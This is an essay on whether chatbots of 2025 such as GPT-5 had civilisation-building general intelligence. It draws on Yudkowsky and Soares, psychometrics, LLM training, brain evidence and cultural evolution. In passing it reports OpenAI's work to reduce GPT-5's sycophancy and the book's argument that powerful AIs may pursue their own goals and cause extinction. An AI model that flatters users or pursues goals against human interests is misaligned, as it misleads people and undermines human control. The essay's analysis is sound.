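# Did the chatbots of 2025 have the general intelligence that made human civilisation possible?

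## What does the question mean, and what was a chatbot in 2025?

General intelligence, as writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the phrase, is the ability to learn and solve problems in many different fields, including ones for which a mind has no built-in preparation. A chess computer lacks it because it can only play chess. Chatbots are harder to judge. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 are large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and are then trained further to be useful in conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. Nearly 700 million people were using it every week when OpenAI released GPT-5, the new system behind it, in August 2025, according to CP24's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025).

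That same summer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were preparing the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. The supplement answers common questions, including, for Chapter 1, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares first tell readers that they may call ChatGPT a general intelligence if they like, then spend the rest of the entry explaining why the label settles so little.

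### Senses of "generally intelligent"

People who call an AI generally intelligent might mean that it has whatever combination of abilities, still poorly understood, gave rise to human civilisation (the civilisation sense). They might mean only that AI is good enough for people to argue loudly over whether it or a human is smarter. Or they might have in mind a later stage, when AI is so plainly smarter than everyone that the argument has stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares add a variant in which the argument has stopped because everyone is dead.

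The answer for GPT-5 depends on which sense is meant. People were already arguing about it in August 2025. At the launch Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", while Yudkowsky and Soares leaned the other way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* has since reported a group of academics' case that current models exceed what we require of a person before crediting them with general intelligence. So the answer is yes if it is enough that people are arguing, but no if the argument must be over. Only the civilisation sense needs further examination. It concerns what the machine can do, whereas the other two concern the people arguing, and fluent talk might be enough to start an argument whatever the machine's other abilities.

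This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that the answer can be yes or no. They see it as progress that the question needs such care, because nobody had to ask it about Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s. They place mid-2025 perhaps halfway between a time when AIs were clearly dumber than humans and a time when it depends on the task. They don't expect the change to happen on an exact day, just as it didn't for chess programs.

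The civilisation sense is imprecise. In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another entry in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use "human-level" for whatever quality lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build and maintain a technological civilisation. This defines the quality by its effect and leaves open what it consists of. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they acknowledge that generality comes in degrees and has no mature formal theory. The best they can offer is that a mind is more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. In practice, they advise looking at how much a thing can learn, not how much it knows.

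### A guess about GPT-5 and a child

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a reasonable guess" that GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child. They grant that it could recite from more textbooks, but say it had "plausibly" memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, while a child plausibly uses deeper mental machinery for comparable tasks, sometimes with better results and sometimes with worse. If pressed to compare, they would say that ChatGPT feels dumber than a human in some deep sense, and not only because of its limited memory for past events.

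Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what makes one pattern deeper than another with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited, avoid the rush hour, or even lay out the streets of another town.

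The guess about the child may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares cite no test of it and give no age for the child, no tasks and no scores. Their own example shows how important a test is. Watching Alice run her usual errands doesn't reveal whether she has a map, and if she had memorised ten million routes, it might take a long time to find one she didn't know. A model trained on much of the public internet could be like that Alice, or it could have something like Beth's map, and its answers to everyday questions would look much the same either way.

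They also don't claim to know what would close the gap. Larger models might be enough. Or the design underlying ChatGPT might be too shallow to support generality, or might lack a component that would require one or more new algorithms.

They can leave this question open because they think little in their argument about risk depends on the answer. The argument rests on broad claims about the future: AI will probably at some point have whatever lets humans build rockets and cities, it will at some point surpass humans, and powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own. Someone can accept or reject these claims without deciding what ChatGPT was in 2025. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* they similarly say that nobody needs to rank ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies on one scale to see AIs improving at an ever wider range of skills.

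They care more about whether an AI is superintelligent, meaning so far beyond human intelligence that no individual or real-world group of people could compete with it in any practically important domain. OpenAI's leaders have since turned to that subject too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human intelligence.

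Yudkowsky and Soares are right that their conclusion does not depend on whether GPT-5 had this intelligence, but the answer matters for timing. If the chatbots of 2025 already had the combination that produced civilisation, the remaining work was to make it stronger. If they lacked part of it, somebody still had to find that part, and nobody could say how long that would take.

### Not IQ, and not economic value

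Two other ideas go by nearly the same name. One is the *g* factor of intelligence testing. Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. He proposed that each mark had two parts, one due to a general factor, *g*, and one specific to the subject. With marks put on a common scale:

French = *a* × *g* + *f*  
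English = *b* × *g* + *e*

Here *f* and *e* are the specific parts, unrelated to *g* and to each other, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly each subject depends on *g*. The correlation between the two subjects is therefore *a* × *b*. *General intelligence*, an article in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives a correlation of 0.67 between French and English, and of 0.88 between French and a central score built from all the tests. If that central score stands in for *g*, English should correlate with *g* at about 0.76, since 0.88 × 0.76 is roughly 0.67.

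This calculation uses only differences between pupils, so an ability that all pupils have equally adds nothing to it. If every child had the same capacity to learn a language, that capacity would not affect *g*, even though no child could earn a mark in French without it. The civilisation sense concerns shared abilities like this one. LessWrong compares this to flight, where an inventor who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, and would waste time on a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons turn more tightly.

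Psychologists have made similar complaints. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews a century of work on test scores and finds little about what, if anything, makes human intelligence special. In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017), Arden and Zietsch object to how researchers on animal minds use *g* and rank species by it. The title is statistically correct, because tests that draw on overlapping sets of separate skills will also correlate. LessWrong does count *g* as some evidence for a general ability, but much weaker evidence than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A high IQ test score proves less about a chatbot than about a person, because the tester can assume that a person has the abilities all humans share but cannot assume that a machine does.

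The other idea is economic. In its charter OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone or something could have general intelligence in the civilisation sense but not in this one, or the reverse. People who lived shortly before farming began presumably had the abilities that later produced cities, yet hardly any of them could have held a modern job without years of training. A collection of systems trained for existing occupations might take over most paid work and still be unable to found a new science.

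The launch of GPT-5 showed that AGI has no agreed definition. Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models* explains the term as performance at or above human level in all cognitive tasks, which is a much stricter standard than human-level performance in most paid work. Altman called the model generally intelligent, but Windows Central reports that he added that it was "still missing something quite important" for AGI as most people define it. The term had legal consequences for a while, because a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the two companies have since dropped the clause. By September 2026 Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

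### How a chatbot of 2025 worked

OpenAI published few details of how it trained GPT-5, but the general method for training large language models is well known. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into numbers. The network combines these with its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To write, the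 trained network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the result.

Programmers do not enter facts or grammar by hand. Any facts or grammar a model has are in its weights because they helped it predict text during training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's training data included public internet text, data from partner organisations, and text that users, trainers and researchers supplied or generated.

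A network that only continues text makes an awkward assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It gave the model conversations typical of real use, scored its replies for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal, which shifted the weights towards less sycophantic replies. On the company's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the earlier GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. OpenAI also notes that a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, is easier to change than the weights but has a more limited effect.

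By 2025 the leading chatbots could also reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning models to write a long internal chain of thought before replying, using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The company reports that the models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Developers could set the amount of reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), more reasoning raised scores by several percentage points on a test of reasoning about scientific charts but did little for simple retrieval from long documents.

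Tools extended what the model could do, although the model itself still produced only text. To search the web, it wrote a request in an agreed format. Software around the model, which engineers call a harness, ran the search and added the results to the text the model processed next. Running a program or searching a file worked the same way. Tools make a large difference to what a test measures. Without web access, GPT-5's main reasoning model answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ChatGPT had browsing switched on by default, so the system people used could look things up.

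Everything the model takes into account at one time has to fit in its context window: the instructions, the conversation so far, the results from tools and its own reasoning. The developer version of GPT-5 had a window of 400,000 tokens, of which up to 272,000, or roughly 200,000 English words, could be input. It performed less well on longer texts. OpenAI tested this by hiding two similar requests in a long text and asking for the answer to one of them. The model scored 95% at lengths up to about 128,000 tokens and 87% at about twice that.

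Once training ended, the weights stayed fixed. The text that GPT-5 had learned from stopped at 30 September 2024, more than ten months before its release, and developers could lock in a dated copy to keep its behaviour consistent (OpenAI, *GPT-5* reference page). Within a conversation, the model could use what a user had just explained because the explanation was in its context window. A product could also save notes and insert them into later conversations. Neither changed the weights. According to CP24, Altman said at the launch that GPT-5 lacked something an AGI ought to have, because it did not keep learning in use.

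### The model and the product

The name "GPT-5" referred to more than one system. In ChatGPT it meant a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that decided which of them should answer. Developers who connected their own software to GPT-5 got the reasoning model alone. When ChatGPT users reached their usage limit, smaller "mini" versions took over, and these could be much less accurate. On SimpleQA without web access, the mini reasoning model got 22% right, against 55% for the full one. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so it adapted to experience while the models that wrote the answers did not.

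A poor answer from ChatGPT may therefore show a limit of the best model, or only that the router sent a hard question to a weaker one. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that this happened on launch day, when the router malfunctioned. The fairest candidate for general intelligence in the civilisation sense is the strongest reasoning model together with the tools that OpenAI supplied, since people also used tools to build civilisation.

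## Why suppose that one set of abilities made civilisation possible?

### The argument from chimpanzees

Anyone who speaks of the abilities that let humans build a civilisation assumes that humans have something chimpanzees lack, and that this explains why humans built rockets and cities. The reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Humans build rockets, cities and scientific theories. Chimpanzees build none of them.
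2. The brains of the two species are broadly alike, though the human one is three to four times larger.
3. Natural selection never favoured skill at astrophysics or engineering, because none of our distant ancestors did either.
4. Humans must therefore do both with abilities that evolved for other purposes and carry over to new fields.
5. Humans surpass chimpanzees in a great many fields at once, so these fields probably share some underlying mental work that human brains do better.

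Yudkowsky has relied on this comparison for years. He used it in December 2017 to answer the AI researcher François Chollet, according to the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. The post presents the analogy as compelling, then starts to question it. Yudkowsky has also defended a rough scale of minds on which all humans fall in one narrow band. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses his scale as its example of that view.

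Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, includes step 3 in his definition of general intelligence. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he says he usually uses the term to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics or category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, despite "literally zero selection pressure" for either. Human brains evolved to solve other problems, and the solution happened to work on millions of unfamiliar tasks. Bensinger grants that human brains "aren't perfectly general". He also suspects that a narrow system could in principle perform open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, but he expects engineers to build general reasoners first.

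The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point with animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, and each would die in the other's surroundings. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed, though their ancestors never had to do either.

The facts in step 1 are beyond dispute, but they don't show how many abilities separate humans from chimpanzees. A bicycle that lacks only its chain is no more use than one that also lacks wheels and pedals. Chimpanzees would build no rockets whether they lacked one ability, lacked a dozen, or had all of them at slightly too low a level.

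LessWrong's article on general intelligence takes the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a strong hint that a species' ability to land probes on Mars goes with its ability to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But with only two species to compare, any two things that humans do and chimpanzees don't, such as playing the violin and writing tax law, will be perfectly correlated. Better evidence is that humans have entered so many fields without time to evolve for any of them. The article itself proposes only that some unknown number of new mental procedures, improvements to old ones, larger brains and other resources together made humans better at mental work that many fields have in common. That is a "combination of abilities", and it would be a further claim to say that they form a single trait.

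Comparing one person with one chimpanzee may also be a mistake. The discussion of *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, a post about how AI might overtake humanity, includes the claim that a human in isolation is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee. One participant replies that humans can learn language, and reports knowing of no chimpanzee that has. This is a good reply about individual ability, but language is of little use to someone who is alone, so an ability can belong to an individual and still be useful only in a group. Experiments on social learning bear on how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees remains once inherited knowledge is taken into account.

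### Bigger brains or different ones?

Step 2 matters because it suggests that evolution did not have to redesign the ape brain to produce humans capable of astronomy. Some of the best evidence comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. She and her colleagues estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. That is close to the number expected in an ordinary primate brain enlarged to human size. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain as heavy as ours would contain far fewer.

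Brain size alone can't be the explanation. Herculano-Houzel's group counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, but nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had about a third as many neurons as a human's. A larger brain seems to help if the extra neurons are in the cortex.

Two brains with the same number of neurons in each region could also be wired differently, and the wiring might be what makes language possible. Humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, according to LessWrong, but small genetic changes can have large effects on how a brain develops. The evidence fits both the view that the human brain is just an enlarged primate brain and the view that it also has a few important changes.

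Yudkowsky and Soares also use brain size as an analogy to suggest that larger models might be enough to close ChatGPT's gap. The analogy works only if a language model already has the right design and is merely too small, as a chimpanzee's brain may be.

### What carried over to new fields?

Selection could have favoured the abilities that astrophysics draws on, even though early humans did not evolve to do astrophysics. People who could judge distances, keep track of favours, make tools and explain themselves to others may have had most of what astronomy needs, once writing and instruments were available. The LessWrong article makes a similar point when it describes programmers as reusing, badly, a visual and an auditory cortex that evolved for life on the savanna. It also points out that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively a much simpler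 problem.

A commenter in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another forum discussion, suspects that the nearest thing to a general module in the brain is a capacity to acquire skills. This capacity would not be intelligent by itself, but with practice and instruction it would produce specialised skills. It would work only in fields that people can translate into kinds of thinking the brain already supports. This account is consistent with step 4, but the abilities that carry over might not carry over to everything.

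Step 5 is true only if the shared mental work exists even where nobody can see it. LessWrong gives the example of an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain and thinks a ship's captain and a smith do entirely different work. Someone who knows a little neuroscience might notice that both trades involve grouping small actions into larger plans and correcting movements while making them. If human brains do these two things better than chimpanzee brains, humans could be better at both trades without having evolved for either. The example is hugely oversimplified, as LessWrong admits, but it shows how step 5 could be true.

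The article then goes too far in arguing that, because learning about the brain has revealed hidden similarities between tasks, we should expect further knowledge to reveal more, and should already believe in more similarity than we can see. Discoveries also reveal hidden differences, and the article includes an example. Some people had seriously predicted that superhuman play at the board game Go would require general AI, but AlphaGo, a program from the company now called Google DeepMind, reached that level without it.

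Go also shows how little we can infer about machines from this argument. Humans may use the same abilities for many jobs because they did not evolve separate ones for each. An engineer can build a separate program for each job, or train one system on examples of them all. So when a chatbot does something for which people need general intelligence, it may be doing it in a different way. The opposite possibility, raised on LessWrong, is that a machine might have general intelligence without the specialised abilities that humans evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. It would then be more general than a chimpanzee but still weaker than a human.

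### All-or-nothing, a matter of degree, or a bundle of skills?

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, believes that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sets out to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sharp change when AI becomes general, though Ruthenis says it does not represent their views.

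The main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any possible computation, given enough time and memory. If the rules fall just short, some computations remain impossible however large the machine that runs them. Ruthenis thinks human minds have passed a similar threshold, because people can imagine and model any mathematical object. They can also treat many details as one thing, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, a mind like this could in principle understand all of it, using pen and paper for whatever it can't hold in memory.

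Ruthenis also argues that an effective mind could hardly work in any other way. Because every mind is smaller than the world it lives in, it has to rely on summaries. It can't know beforehand what kind of summary the next subject will need, so it has to be able to form any kind.

Neither argument establishes an all-or-nothing property of intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s is Turing-complete apart from its limited memory, but it would never have worked out the law of gravity by itself, so something more than Turing-completeness must have made humans different. Every animal has to summarise a world larger than itself, and most survive with a few summaries that suit their own surroundings.

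The view is also difficult to test. Ruthenis allows that a mind may need to grow into its generality, just as people with brains of modern size lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before civilisation began. At first the general part might have few resources and habit might usually override it, so the system would look much like one without it. Ruthenis believes that large language models lack the general part, but that outside tests can't easily settle the matter. If you tell a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2. Ruthenis explains this as putting new values into a familiar kind of problem. Someone else could call it a small piece of general reasoning, and the answer is consistent with both explanations.

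Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree, and their examples make this plausible. Deep Blue could play chess but not even checkers. A variant of AlphaGo's method broke earlier records at chess and also excelled at Atari video games, but it could not have driven to the store for milk. The futurist Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI as working "at human levels or better" at a specific function. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that such a system still ranks below humans on the usual scale of minds because it can do so few things. Even if generality is a matter of degree, it could increase suddenly, since one new component might greatly widen the range of things a system can do.

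It is also possible that there are only many separate skills, but even then it can make sense to say that one person is smarter than another. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two siblings, one who composes better classical music and one who writes better novels. Nobody can say which of them is smarter. But if the novelist were better at two thousand things and the composer at only one, it would be a little silly to insist that they were equally smart. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence does consist of multiple skills, but that the skills overlap substantially.

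The example of the two thousand skills shows that an overall comparison can make sense without a single scale, but not that the skills have a common source. The sister might have learned each skill separately, as Alice might memorise two thousand routes, and she would still be ahead by the same margin.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks. The idea that a hidden property called intelligence produces this performance is a further assumption, which they call realism and advise evaluators to drop. In their thought experiment, engineers design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that "athletic intelligence" exists and tries to build it. Another simply aims for good results across all three sports, which doesn't require that assumption.

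Someone choosing a chatbot for office work can follow this advice. It is less helpful for the civilisation sense of general intelligence, which is partly about what a mind can do in a field that doesn't exist yet and so has no scores to average. To expect success there, one needs a reason beyond the earlier scores to think that whatever produced them, whether a single core or several abilities to learn, will keep working.

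### LeCun, Hassabis and whether humans are general at all

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was leaving his post as chief AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans are highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example of chess, at which "we suck" because the human brain doesn't have the memory to search enough possible moves. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), he thinks people seem general to themselves because they can handle the problems they can imagine and never notice failing at the many they can't.

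Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that in theory a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximately such systems. He thought it amazing that humans could invent chess at all, along with the rest of modern civilisation "from science to 747s", using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

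A few months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything, which they doubt, real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. They also object that it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it.

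They are right about unlimited resources. What a brain could do with endless memory doesn't help explain what brains have done, and the old home computer would pass the same theoretical test. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is much stronger, because it repeats step 3. Goldfeder and colleagues credit humans with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize", though only within the range for which evolution equipped us. Either that range includes chess, astrophysics and aircraft design, in which case it is very wide and the disagreement is mostly about the word "general", or humans have gone outside it.

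The charge of circularity is weaker against the civilisation sense of general intelligence than against grander ideas of AGI, because "whatever let humans build a civilisation" openly takes humans as its reference point and implies nothing about other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that human intelligence is not universal, and an article on LessWrong gives an example of a problem that no general mind could be expected to solve, which is recovering a long random text from a secure cryptographic fingerprint of it. The article warns that such cases don't make it unremarkable that humans can learn so much more than chimpanzees. Carlsen loses to computers at chess, but a chimpanzee can't learn the rules. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly note that some animals navigate by echo far better than people can, but people were able to build sonar.

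At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, LeCun again called humans "extremely specialised" and listed route planning and solving equations among the things they do terribly, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In the same speech he named adaptability as the hallmark of true intelligence, which is very close to what his opponents mean by generality.

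### General over which tasks?

Some of this dispute can be put mathematically. Suppose a system gets scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on at different tasks, and the tasks make up shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of everything it has to do. Its average performance is then:

average = *p*₁ × *s*₁ + *p*₂ × *s*₂ + …

A system might score 0.9 at reading and 0.2 at finding its way through a forest. The same system would average 0.83 if nine tasks in ten were reading, but 0.27 if nine in ten were in the forest. Majumdar (2026) concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use.

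In the proof, Majumdar picks a task at which some system does well and another at which it does worse, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes if the first task is the only one tested and fails if the second is. This shows that the verdict depends on the choice of tasks, but hardly anyone would call a chess computer general because it passed a test consisting only of chess.

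Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, but the theorem supports this only for a system that already fails as often as the standard allows. If the standard allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, making it fall short requires replacing a little over 4% of the mix with tasks it fails.

Majumdar and LeCun's group also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next. Most people would say 0. But if we count every possible continuation equally, the next digit is 0 in half of them and 1 in the other half, so no method of guessing does better than chance. Averaged over all conceivable worlds in this way, a human learns no better than a chimpanzee, and neither does better than random guessing. The theorems are correct, but our world has a great deal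 of regularity, and the question is whether humans or chimpanzees learn more in it.

So the mathematics rules out a mind that is best at everything, and it rules out calling any mind general without specifying a range of tasks. Majumdar also says that human competence reflects a narrow ecological and cultural range, but argues for this with examples, such as our failure at large-scale arithmetic, and doesn't prove it mathematically.

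Although comparisons depend on the choice of tasks, not all of them are arbitrary. Suppose the sister is ahead by 0.1 at each of her two thousand skills, and her sibling is ahead by 0.5 at music. The sibling would come out ahead on average only if music counted for more than a sixth of the total, though it is one skill among 2,001. If the tasks are those that went into building cities, the choice would have to be even more lopsided for a chimpanzee to come out ahead of a human. The choice matters far more for a chatbot, because it can be well ahead of most people at recalling textbooks and well behind them at tasks that every builder of a city had to manage.

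## How much was due to individual minds, and how much to accumulated culture?

People who built cities had learned from other people most of what they knew about growing grain, firing bricks and keeping accounts. Comparing humans with chimpanzees therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from individual brains and how much from cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. The answer affects which abilities to look for in a chatbot such as GPT-5. If civilisation came mainly from copying and slow improvement, a modest ability to learn from others and add a little might count for more than the cleverness that would matter if it came mainly from clever individuals.

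### The cognitive niche

*The Cognitive Niche* (2010), by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, gives a well-known account that starts with individual minds. Pinker takes up a puzzle from Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace could not see why evolution would give foragers a brain nearly as good as a philosopher's when they had no use for philosophy. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development.

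Pinker's answer starts from the fact that, apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved armour, poison or speed to protect itself. Evolving a way round these defences takes many generations, but a person can think of a trap in an afternoon, too quickly for the prey to evolve a defence. Pinker follows the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore in calling this way of life the cognitive niche.

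He thinks that technical know-how, cooperation with non-relatives and grammatical language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so people can help others a great deal by sharing knowledge while giving up little themselves. That makes knowledge ideal for exchanging favours, though only among people who cooperate. Language greatly increases what they can exchange. If a speaker has ten choices of word at each position, there are about 10²⁰ possible twenty-word sentences.

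Pinker's example is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, filled it with smoke from burning termite nest material, and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. After they had dug several holes without success, one man knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest on the spot. An onlooker could hardly tell which was which, because the trick with the vine might have been generations old.

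Pinker explains how such minds could also do science by pointing to the way people reuse ideas about space and force. We say that a meeting "went from 3:00 to 4:00" and that an inheritance "went to Fred". The logic carries over with the words. If an object moves from one place to another, it is now in the second place and was not there before, and the same holds for property that passes from Michael to Lisa. This reuse may explain how people can do astrophysics, which no ancestor needed. But Pinker also says that scientific reasoning takes effort, and that the adaptations to the cognitive niche are "insufficient" for modern science and government. People acquire the rest through history and education. So culture plays a large part in his account of civilisation, though he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

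### The cultural niche

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they argue that this is not enough to explain how people came to live in almost every habitat on land. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C.

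The Inuit who lived there made winter clothes from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with sinew thread, using needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They burned seal fat in carved stone lamps and built snow houses with entrance tunnels that kept the heat in. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, so they made short ones and lashed a web of sinew to the back to stop them breaking. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work all this out alone.

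European explorers tested this unintentionally. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years, and ice trapped it at King William Island. Boyd writes in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit have raised children for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik people, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived.

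Franklin's crew had other disadvantages besides ignorance. A party of 129 men needs far more food than a small Inuit camp, and the crew may also have had lead poisoning from their tins. But they had ordinary human intelligence and about two years, and still did not acquire the skills they needed. Amundsen's success is also evidence for individual ability, because he mastered much of the Netsilik way of life in two winters, which no chimpanzee could have done even with their help.

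A community can also lose knowledge while its members remain as intelligent as before. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the following decades found the group without kayaks, bows or the three-pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. The survivors remembered these things but did not know how to make them. They did not work it out in about forty years, but they adopted the lost technology at once when migrants from Baffin Island arrived around 1862.

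Copying does not automatically make a group better off. Suppose the right technique is worth 10 units of food and working it out takes effort worth 4, so a person who learns alone ends up with 6. Someone who copies avoids that effort and gets the full 10, provided the technique still works. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and fewer people notice when the herds move or the climate shifts. Copying remains the better choice until copied techniques are right only 60% of the time. Copiers then also average 6, and the group does no better than when everybody learned alone.

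Boyd and colleagues use this result, which comes from earlier mathematical models, to argue that social learning must help the group produce better techniques as well as saving effort. People can rely on their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is not. They can start from a decent bow and make small changes, which are more likely to help than large ones. They can also copy whoever is most successful, combining one person's bow with another's way of tying sinew, without knowing why either works.

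The kayak keel of West Greenland developed partly by accident. Kayaks there veered off course before hunters could aim their guns. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of European ships' rudders, but it was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied him, made worse versions and hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates steadied the kayak, and hunters improved them over the next fifty years. The keel owed much to luck and imitation, but Reimer had still identified a problem and borrowed a possible solution from a different kind of boat.

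### A wheel that improved without better understanding

If people improve inventions by working out why they succeed, understanding should rise along with performance. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass lay.

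French university students took part in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their results. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of ten for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

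In another fourteen chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors that mattered. Those who inherited a correct theory of only one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

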